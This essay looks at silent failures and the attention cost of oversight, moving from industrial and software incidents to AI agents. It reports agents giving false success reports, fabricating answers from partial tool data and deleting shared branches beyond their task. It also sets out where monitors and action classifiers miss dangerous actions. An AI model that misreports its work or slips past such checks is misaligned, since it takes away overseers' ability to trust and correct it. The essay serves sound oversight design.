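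A record that reaches nobody is often the easiest of these faults to fix, because the team already has the information and only has to put it where someone will see it.

### Searching, and remembering to search

Until the team does that, the operator has to search for something the system has already recorded. Opening all 20 agents' records takes 40 minutes, and an operator who opens two at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding the right one. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests choosing records more selectively, for example those that contain tool errors or show suspiciously few steps. That helps with faults that leave such traces, but an agent can skip a library without leaving any.

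The operator also has to remember to search. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right time prospective memory. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* distinguishes tasks that have a cue, such as depositing a cheque when you see the bank, from tasks that depend on keeping track of time, such as turning off the stove in ten minutes. A record that the system doesn't show the operator provides no cue. A calendar reminder to check the logs every Monday would provide one, but it would appear even when there was nothing to find, and people learn to dismiss reminders like that.

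Hospitals have the same problem with test results that arrive after a patient has gone home. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* reviews research in which 41% of patients left with at least one result pending, and more than 60% of the discharging doctors were unaware of these results. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child whose urine test showed a bacterial infection. The discharging team didn't know the test was pending, and nobody followed it up. The child came back several days later needing intensive care, but recovered fully.

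### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a botched software installation. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag set off Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg.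 The server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders turned into four million trades.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's system monitoring could have prevented the loss.

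The emails reached employees' inboxes but were still unsurfaced records, because employees had to open messages they normally skipped to learn what was in them. Knight had never set the emails up as alarms, so it would be unfair to the recipients to call them ignored alarms. The faulty installation was also a silent failure until 9:30, even though the emails had recorded it, because it produced no signal that anyone was expected to act on.

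Once the market opened, the failure became visible but was hard to interpret. Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. But the monitoring display didn't show the account's limit, and the account held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. In one attempt at a fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Nobody used the emails, which named the function responsible, to diagnose the problem.

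Reading the emails might not have been enough. Knight had meant to get rid of Power Peg, so an employee could have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news. At best, an employee who read the emails would have had an hour and a half to investigate.

The important emails are also easy to pick out in hindsight. Suppose that reviewing one stream of automatic messages costs $100 per trading day, or about $25,000 a year, and that Knight would have had to review 1,000 streams to be sure of including this one. The total would be about $25 million a year, which would still pay off if it prevented a loss of this size once every 18 years.

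### GitLab's undelivered warnings

On 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, were repairing the standby copy of its database when one of them started deleting the data on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that when staff went to get the daily backup, its storage location was empty.

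The backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error. When the program failed, the system that ran it emailed a notice. But the receiving server rejected these emails because nobody had set them up for DMARC, a standard that helps mail servers reject messages from forged senders.

By luck, an engineer had copied the database for a test about six hours before the deletion. GitLab restored that copy, but the service was down for about 18 hours, and the company lost the changes made after the copy. It estimated that the loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

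GitLab writes that the backup procedure "failed silently", which fits the definition used here. Unlike Knight's employees, GitLab's engineers had no emails they could have opened. They could have found only an empty storage location, and people notice a missing record only if they expect one and check for it. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups.

The two companies therefore needed different repairs. Knight could have sent its existing messages somewhere more useful. GitLab could have corrected its email settings, but another delivery fault would have hidden the next failure. Under GitLab's current backup policy, a missing backup triggers an alert, so the warning no longer depends on the failed program sending a notice. GitLab also regularly restores backups of its databases and code to check that they work.

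### Transcripts too long to read

AI agents rarely have GitLab's problem, because their transcripts record nearly every message, command and result. But agents write far more than their users have time to read, so most of a transcript goes unread.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary lab work. They found that people auditing a finished run face information that is scattered across plans, action logs, tool calls and the agent's memory, and is "too much, too fragmented, and too difficult to interpret".

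In one study, five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. To name the two cities, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a user would need nearly half an hour to read them.

One task at the laboratory was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed, then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

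A line reading "flies averaged: 1" would have exposed the shortcut at a glance, but someone would have had to know beforehand to show that number. Passi and Singh therefore want agent developers to choose what to show based on the task and the user, instead of showing everything. Their fieldwork consists of a few detailed cases, so it can't show how often a transcript contains something its user needed to know.

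Two larger studies suggest that this is common. Users mostly learn what is in a transcript from the agent's final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' own records. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. When a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6 minutes). These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they don't measure the user's attention.

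*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested agents on long chains of difficult programming tasks. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. Such a report was weak evidence of success, since 57% of the steps that came with one had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. In many failures, the transcript contained evidence of the defect. For example, one agent's own checking tool flagged 11 methods, and the agent decided they were acceptable.

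Better access to transcripts would not reveal every mistake. An agent that misreads a specification and writes tests to match may leave no sign that anything is wrong.

Another AI system could do some of the reading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes an auditing agent that sorts through a trading agent's records and drafts findings for a person to approve. The auditor cannot alter the records, and it uses a different family of AI model because a similar one might share the trading agent's blind spots. Passi and Singh warn against relying on an agent's account of its own reasoning, which is often inaccurate or incomplete. A separate auditor partly avoids this problem, but the person who approves its findings still has to decide how much of the underlying record to check.

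### When to surface a record

Showing a record costs attention every time, and leaving it in a log means that someone has to search for it and may find it late. Over a week, surfacing a type of record is worthwhile if

s + m × d × L > n × c

where s is the cost of regular searching, m is the number of these records that matter, d is how many days later a search finds them on average, L is the loss per day of delay, n is the number of records shown, and c is the attention cost of each.

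Suppose the team's agents skip seven library updates a week. Most skips are harmless, but about one in 35, or one every five weeks, holds up other work and costs $50 for each day it goes unnoticed. Every Monday the operator opens the latest record from each of the 20 agents, which takes 40 minutes and costs $40 at $60 an hour. The latest records are enough because an agent keeps listing a skipped library until someone resolves the conflict.

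A skip can happen on any night of the week, so the Monday search finds it an average of three days later than a morning message would. Searching and delay together cost

$40 + 0.2 × 3 × $50 = $70 a week

Adding a line to the morning message for each new skip costs 7 × $1 = $7 a week, if each line takes a minute to read and consider. This saves $63 a week, so if a developer needs two hours to change the script, the team recovers the $120 in two weeks.

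Changing how often the operator searches doesn't help. Searching every day removes the delay but costs $280 a week. Searching every four weeks costs $10 a week, but the average delay grows to 13.5 days and the total rises to $145. These figures assume the operator never forgets to search or overlooks a skip.

The same test shows what to leave in the log. Suppose each agent also records 50 libraries that it checked and found up to date, for a total of 7,000 entries a week. Even at one second each, the operator would need almost two hours to read them, and none would require any action.

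### Whether surfacing more creates more alarms

The skips belong in the morning message, where they interrupt nobody. Each surfaced record is one more thing to read, and people who receive too many messages may stop taking them seriously. If each skip instead triggered an alert that interrupted other work, and the operator needed ten minutes to get back into that work, each one would cost $11 instead of $1. Seven would cost $77 a week, more than the $70 for searching.

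Even there, the list can grow too long. If there were 100 skips a week but no more important ones than before, showing them all would cost $100, more than the Monday search. The team would then need to pick out the important skips, perhaps by showing only those that block another update.

Automatic selection can work well when problems are common. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with its transcript. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But their published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. If such claims were rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags would be false alarms.

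Hospitals provide some evidence that sending records to the people who need them can help. *Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department* examined six kinds of test and found that, for all six, sending results to staff members' mobile devices was associated with a shorter wait before the next step in care. This is a correlation, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

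A record can be delivered and still go unread. At the hospital that treated the child with the urine infection, doctors took an average of 8.4 days to mark results in their electronic in-baskets as done, and departments ranged from 0.4 to 44 days. Some doctors may have read the results long before marking them, but a result that sits unread in a full in-basket for weeks goes unnoticed, as Knight's emails did.

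## Preventing silent failure and managing attention are different problems

A doctor with a full in-basket may overlook a test result. If the hospital's software never sends the result, even a doctor who reads everything will miss it. A shorter in-basket would help the overloaded doctor, but it would do nothing about the unsent result.

The unsent result is a silent failure because it gives no signal to the people or machines meant to respond. Such a failure may still leave traces, such as Knight's unread emails and GitLab's rejected error notices. If a supervising program restarts every agent that crashes, the crashes aren't silent, even if no person hears of them, because the program was meant to respond and did.

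### How to make failures produce a signal

The simplest method is to make the machine stop on error. Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka* describes a 1905 power loom that halted when a thread broke or ran out. A loom without this device could go on weaving damaged cloth, so someone had to watch it constantly. The device let one operator run several looms. Toyota still uses the principle in its car factories, where a stopped machine lights up a board and workers need to respond only then.

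Software often keeps running after an error. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test run in which an AI model rejected every request because of one wrong setting, and the surrounding software discarded the error. Every task failed after a single call to the model, but the run finished and left a plausible log. The researchers recommend stopping the run with a conspicuous error message whenever such an error occurs, and checking that each task made a minimum number of calls.

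Stopping matters especially when an agent would otherwise work from incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) set up faults in agents' tools across 2,100 runs. When they set a tool to return only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system refused access outright, only 15% of runs ended with a wrong answer, and 78% ended with no result or an admission that the data was unavailable.

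Because of the refusals, only 7% of those runs reached the right answer, compared with 40% of the partial-data runs, though the partial-data fault sometimes had no effect.

Warning an agent about a suspect result is less effective than withholding the result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that were told a result had failed a check still reported it in 64% of runs. When a quarter of cases had faults, agents using software that could withhold suspect results answered 67% of tasks and left the rest unanswered. They got 3.3% of their answers wrong, compared with about 25% without the software.

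Stopping on error works only if the program can detect the error, and a program that waits forever for a reply never detects one. A watchdog timer covers this case with a separate countdown that the program resets each time it completes a step. If the program gets stuck, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the program or raises an alarm. For an agent whose steps rarely take more than ten minutes, a 30-minute countdown would catch a stall with few false alarms. Each reset should depend on progress, because if activity were enough, an agent that repeats the same failing command all night would keep resetting the countdown.

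A watchdog on the agent's own computer stops working if that computer loses power. With a heartbeat, the agent's computer instead sends a regular signal to another machine, which raises an alarm when the signal stops. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* explains how to monitor an alarm system this way. Engineers create an alert that is always on, and the alarm system sends it to an outside service every few minutes. The service contacts a person only if the alerts stop arriving.

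An alert triggered by a missing signal can even reveal a job that never started. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 silent incidents in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. One new job passed its tests but never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, so it produced no error or log. An outside service set up to receive a daily signal from the job would have sent an alert when none arrived, but only if somebody had remembered to register the job with it. Wu eventually fixed the problem with a program that compares the list of intended jobs with the actual schedule.

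A heartbeat shows that its sender is running, but the work may still not be getting done. An end-to-end test transaction checks the work itself by sending a known request through the whole system and comparing the result with the right answer. Every night, the team could give its agents a dummy library that has a known new version. The test would pass only if an agent installed that version and the update appeared in the morning message. This adds one job a night, and a real library could still fail in a way that the dummy doesn't.

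### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in which the system passed its own checks while its users had trouble. It defines a gray failure as a case where at least one application (a program or a person) using the system observes that it is unhealthy, but the system's own observer finds it healthy.

For example, a server's request handler can get stuck while its heartbeat keeps running. In one kind of Azure incident, virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats reached the monitoring software by a different route, so repairs didn't begin until a customer complained.

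Partial failures can be worse than complete ones. Data centre networks send traffic around a switch that has stopped, but typically not around one that randomly drops data. Suppose a request goes out to 20 servers, each time through one of four switches chosen at random. The chance that it uses a particular switch at least once is

1 − (3/4)^20 = 99.7%

One faulty switch can therefore slow almost every such request. Adding spare switches makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

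Huang and colleagues recommend measuring more than whether a component is up or down, and sending test traffic that imitates users. They acknowledge that a cloud provider can't track how every customer uses the system, and that heavy testing can burden a system that is already struggling.

With AI agents, the user may not see the fault either. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug gave a language model error messages instead of notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent out as a routine digest. Even so, people reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures Wu studied. That share comes from one system with an attentive owner, and the study excluded failures that automatic tests had caught.

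### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in North America without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had failed earlier that afternoon without alerting the operators. An investigation by NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, established what happened in the control room.

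The software froze at 14:14 while processing an alarm. EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, which reprints much of NERC's account, describes what happened next. The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, and a backup took over with the software still frozen. The backup failed at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the computer support staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and nobody checked with the operators.

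Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines to contact with overgrown trees, and its operators received no alarms. Other organisations phoned to report trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because they conflicted with the operators' own outdated information. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they would have been only partly handicapped, since other displays still worked.

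NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists the lack of any system for detecting alarm failure among the causes, along with the failure to cut back trees. NERC judged each of these necessary for the blackout. It also noted that the operators took about 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software, although scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in that time.

A test alarm sent through the alarm software every five minutes would have been better than a heartbeat from the server, because the server kept running for 27 minutes after the alarms froze. If a separate machine had alerted the operators after two missing tests, they would have known by about 14:25, some 40 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

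Another monitor stopped working the same day. An analyst at MISO, the organisation coordinating the grid in FirstEnergy's region, switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid every five minutes. The analyst fixed a problem with the program, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40.

NERC now expects grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm software fails. Its *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples, and says the monitor must not fail at the same time as the software it watches.

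But the monitor can fail too. In Wu's system, a watchdog was dead for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Another 67 automatic checks contained no working code and passed every time for months. Wu found them after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed. Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes one way to avoid an endless chain of monitors. A few monitoring servers in different places monitor each other and all the others. A constant signal tests the path their alerts take, and an alarm goes off if the signal stops. Breaking things on purpose is still worthwhile, because two monitors can share the same mistake.

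### Two questions, four systems

Preventing silent failure requires every important failure to produce a signal. Engineers can largely test this by causing failures and checking whether the right signals appear. Managing attention requires knowing how much attention all the signals take up and whether people can still act on them, so engineers have to observe the people who receive them.

A system can do well on either question and badly on the other:

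| | People can handle the signals | The signals exhaust people |
|---|---|---|
| Every important failure produces a signal | A loom that stops when a thread breaks | 20 agents that page their operator about every failure, retry and warning |
| Some important failures are silent | GitLab's backups before the 2017 outage | A coding agent that asks before every command but reports success without checking the result |

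Suppose the 20 agents each send 15 pages a night, and each page takes a minute to read. The operator then spends five hours a night reading all 300. The system is technically safe and never fails silently, but nobody could run it for long.

GitLab's backups were the reverse. They took up no attention at all, which probably felt like good engineering until someone needed a backup.

A system's place in the table depends on which failures count as important. A loom that halts when a thread breaks may still weave the wrong pattern without stopping. The team therefore has to list the failures it cares about before it can claim that none of them is silent.

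### Counting the messages from 20 agents

The two aims conflict when every job reports its success to a person. A crashed job sends no report, so the operator can detect the crash, but only by reading the reports every night and noticing that one is missing.

Suppose the team's 20 agents each do one job between 22:00 and 06:00, and on a bad night one of them crashes at 02:14 without reporting an error. Heartbeats, where the team uses them, come every five minutes, which makes 96 per agent and 1,920 in all. Leaving aside the agents' questions, which need answers under any design, the operator receives:

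| Design | Messages on a good night | Messages on the bad night |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents report only the errors they detect | 0 | 0 |
| Every job reports success to the operator | 20 | 19 |
| Every heartbeat goes to the operator | 1,920 | about 1,875 |
| A machine reads the heartbeats and reports only their absence | 0 | 1 |

If agents report only errors, the crash produces no message. If they also report successes, the operator can detect the crash only by noticing 19 messages instead of 20, and FirstEnergy's operators missed a much larger gap. Those success messages also add up to 7,300 a year. If a computer monitors heartbeats instead, the crash produces one message, and the operator reads nothing on a night when nothing fails. This prevents silent failure and saves the operator's attention, because a computer can reliably count 1,920 signals.

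If one heartbeat in 1,000 gets lost in the network, alerting on every missing one would produce about two false alarms a night. Waiting for two missing in a row would cut this to about one every 500 nights, if the losses are independent, and would delay a true alarm by only five minutes. If the whole network fails, the monitor should send one alert about the network rather than 20 about the agents. An outside service also has to check that the monitor is running.

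Prometheus' *Alerting*, the official guidance for a widely used monitoring system, makes a similar trade-off for scheduled jobs. It recommends as few alerts as possible. For a job that runs every four hours, it suggests alerting a person only after ten hours without a success. Such a job runs 2,190 times a year. If one run in 50 fails at random, alerting on every failure would produce about 44 alerts a year, while two failures in a row would happen about once a year. In exchange for fewer alerts, the team accepts that some failures go unreported for several hours.

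Efforts to reduce messages can also create silent failures. Wu's assistant had a filter to keep it from disturbing its owner during quiet hours, but during a nine-hour outage the filter blocked even the emergency channel. Another time, an agent saved its notes in a file reserved for controlling heartbeats. This made the assistant answer every message with "HEARTBEAT_OK", which another part of the system removed as unnecessary, so the owner received no replies for 13 hours.

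Neither success messages nor heartbeats prove that an agent did its job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are done, 76% of failures came with a false claim of success. The machine that monitors the heartbeats should therefore also check each result.

### Whether an ignored signal is a silent failure

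One could object that these are a single problem. If an alert about a crash arrives among 300 others and nobody reads it, the result is the same as if there had been no alert. Wu's definition of silent failure supports this view, since it covers any failure "whose error signal never reaches a human in actionable form". By that standard, a failure is silent if the operator is too exhausted to act on the alert.

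The two factors in the objection can be written as a formula. Let s be the share of important failures that produce a signal, and r the share of those signals that people act on correctly. Then

share of important failures dealt with = s × r

The objection is right that only the product of s and r matters to someone harmed by a missed failure. But s and r need different remedies, and a remedy for one can lower the other. Suppose 90% of important failures produce a signal (s) and people act correctly on 80% of those signals (r), so they deal with 72% of the failures. If the team then adds enough alerts to raise s to 99%, but the extra load lowers r to 60%, people deal with only 59% of the failures.

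To choose a remedy, the team can ask whether a rested person who read every signal meant for them would have known about the failure. At the Milford Haven refinery, alarms came too fast to handle, so fewer alarms would have helped. At FirstEnergy, the software froze and the alarms never came, so operators would not have known about the failure even with fewer alarms or more rest.

The formula also leaves out how much attention oversight takes. If s and r are both 100%, people deal with every failure, but they may spend all day doing it. Treating this burden as a kind of silent failure would hide it.

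Still, the objection is right that counting alerts as proof of oversight is dangerous. A team that sends an alert for every failure may believe it has solved the problem even though nobody reads the alerts.

Oversight can itself fail silently when reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that human scrutiny can weaken long before any particular failure gets through. Careless approvals look the same as careful ones, so this decline produces no signal.

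The methods for detecting silent failure in machines can also help monitor human reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait and how quickly reviewers approve them, and planting known faults to see whether reviewers catch them. Planting faults tests the system end to end, including the reviewer. If a reviewer who normally catches 90% of planted faults catches only five out of ten in one week, the team should look for a cause, because chance alone would produce a result that bad less than once in 500 weeks.

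If the test shows that the reviewer is overloaded, another alert would only give them more to read. Reid and colleagues' remedies include slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones and adding reviewers.

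## Engineering practices that reduce the cost of oversight

An overloaded team can slow its agents down, which gets less work done, or add reviewers, which costs more in wages. It can also reduce the load by sending people fewer requests or making each one quicker to handle. Halving both the number of requests and the time each one takes would cut the total time to a quarter, but the actual saving is smaller because the easiest requests are usually eliminated first, and the remaining ones take longer than average.

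### Which problems deserve a page

A page is an alert sent to someone's phone that calls for an immediate response. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* sets four conditions for sending one. The problem must be urgent, the person must be able to act on it, the response must require thought, and the problem should be new. If the response is always the same, the team should automate it. Google treats pages as a heavy demand on people's time because they interrupt work or sleep, and it estimates that an engineer can react with real urgency only a few times a day.

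Suppose one of the team's 20 agents crashes at 02:14. The team loses at most a night's work, so the crash isn't urgent and belongs in the morning message. A download that failed once and then succeeded needs no action and belongs in the log.

Google once ignored these conditions with Bigtable, its internal database service. The performance target was based on average speed, which the slowest 5% of requests dragged down. Engineers got emails when the service was close to missing the target and pages when it missed. They spent so much time sorting through these alerts that they often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily switched to an easier target, based on the speed that three-quarters of requests achieved, and turned off the emails. Engineers used the time this saved to fix the underlying faults.

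Google reports that the service improved faster as a result, though it gives no figures. But while the easier target applied, the slowest quarter of requests could get much slower without triggering a page.

A team can also receive too few pages. Google's *Being On-Call* warns that engineers who rarely deal with the live system become overconfident or underconfident, and discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. Google therefore wants every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, and runs practice exercises.

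### Error budgets

A team that pages only for urgent problems needs a way to measure urgency. One common measure is the error budget, the number of failures a service can have and still meet its target. If 99.9% of requests must succeed over 30 days, the budget is 0.1% of requests, or 1,000 in every million.

The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the rate the target permits. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, which is 720 hours, so each hour uses 1/720 of it. One hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses

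14.4 × 1/720 = 2%

of the budget. For a 99.9% target, this means that 1.44% of requests are failing. If that continued, the budget would run out in 50 hours.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, meaning such targets) recommends these starting points:

| Burn rate | Measured over | Budget used | Response |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | Page someone |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | Page someone |
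| 1 | 3 days | 10% | Open a ticket for a working day |

A simpler rule would send an alert whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reached 0.1%. That rule could produce 144 alerts a day for a service that was still meeting its target. The burn-rate rule sends no alert for small blips but sends one quickly when the trouble is serious. In a complete outage, the average error rate over the past hour passes the rule's 1.44% threshold after about 52 seconds. Google also requires a high burn rate over the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the service recovers.

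These rules work badly for services with few requests. Under a 99.9% target, a service that gets ten requests an hour can have only seven failures in 30 days. A single failure raises its hourly error rate to 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 and enough to page someone. The rules can also miss outages when the target is loose. With a 90% target, even a complete outage uses only 1.4% of the error budget in an hour, so an alert set at 2% an hour never fires.

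The team's 20 agents do only 600 jobs in 30 days, so with a 99.9% target the first crash would use more than the whole budget. A 95% target would allow 30 crashes, or one a night. The team could then list a single crash in the morning message and send an alert only if, say, five agents crashed in one night, which would use a sixth of the month's budget. But only failures that the software detects count against the budget, so an agent that falsely reports success uses none of it.

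### Limits set in advance

When an agent asks for approval of every command, its user often answers much the same question dozens of times. The user can instead answer it once by setting a limit in advance. In an isolated environment, or sandbox, the operating system restricts which files an agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. The agent works freely inside those limits and asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond them.

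Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, which would cut 50 prompts to eight. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland of Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops, so the figures don't show which sandbox works better. Neither figure shows whether people examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

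Limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) notes that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. Agents can also waste time when they don't recognise a limit. Cursor's agents kept retrying the same blocked command until the developers changed the error message to show which limit was responsible and, in some cases, include a suggestion to request more access.

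A limit on an agent can permit more than its author intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that allowing an agent to contact a service gives it access to all of that service's functions, not just the one it needs. Isolation also hid one of Anthropic's products from customers' security software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but they can't monitor the agent live in the same way.

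Permission rules are more specific than a sandbox. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule can allow an action, deny it, or require the agent to ask first. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and follows the first match. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the AI model, enforces these rules, so a model that misreads its instructions can't override them.

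Users under pressure from prompts tend to write rules that are far too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which removed most of the protection along with the prompts, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff.

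### Auto mode as a worked case

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It handles a proposed action in this order:

1. Deny and ask rules come first, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains, and they still block or prompt as usual.
2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which users can inspect later through version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files). Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the classifier.
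3. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands and any change outside the project. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model considers the same action again with more reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. As a result, it sometimes lacks context. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up.

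Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. If no user is present, the program ends instead.

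Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

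In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A low false-alarm rate can still matter over a long run. At 0.4%, an agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions requiring a check will receive about 20 false blocks, enough to end an overnight run. False alarms also complicate a finding that Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports from the software company Gusto. About 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. But if a session contained 25 harmless actions requiring a check, the chance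 of at least one false block would be

1 − 0.996^25 = 9.5%

so false alarms alone could explain the figure.

Auto mode clearly reduces interruptions. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The evidence about harm is less certain. Among Anthropic's flagged sessions of real work, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Harm counted as serious if it rated at least seven on a ten-point scale, with a seven being damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

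Nobody assigned users to the two modes at random, and the percentages apply only to sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. If those systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, harmful flagged sessions would have made up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

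OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
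| Received approval from the reviewer | 713 |
| Blocked, but the agent found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Blocked, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The sandbox prevented most interruptions, and the reviewer prevented nearly all the rest.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but Trębacz and colleagues do not compare this result with the harm that occurs under manual approval. They also caution that the reviewer guarantees nothing. It checks only actions that leave the sandbox, and a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless.

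### Approving plans and undoing steps

Some decisions need a person, but a team can make them easier. A person who approves a plan makes one decision instead of many small ones, while changing direction is still easy. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, probably because a plan gives them more to judge.

Many developers seem to want something between approving every step and checking only the result. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who used coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. However, people may not catch more mistakes under the arrangement they prefer.

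An approved plan can leave out a dangerous detail. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent selected branches on the shared server by matching their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to "delete old branches" would not have revealed this, but one that listed the branches and their location would have. The agent may depart from even a detailed plan, so its actions need a separate check.

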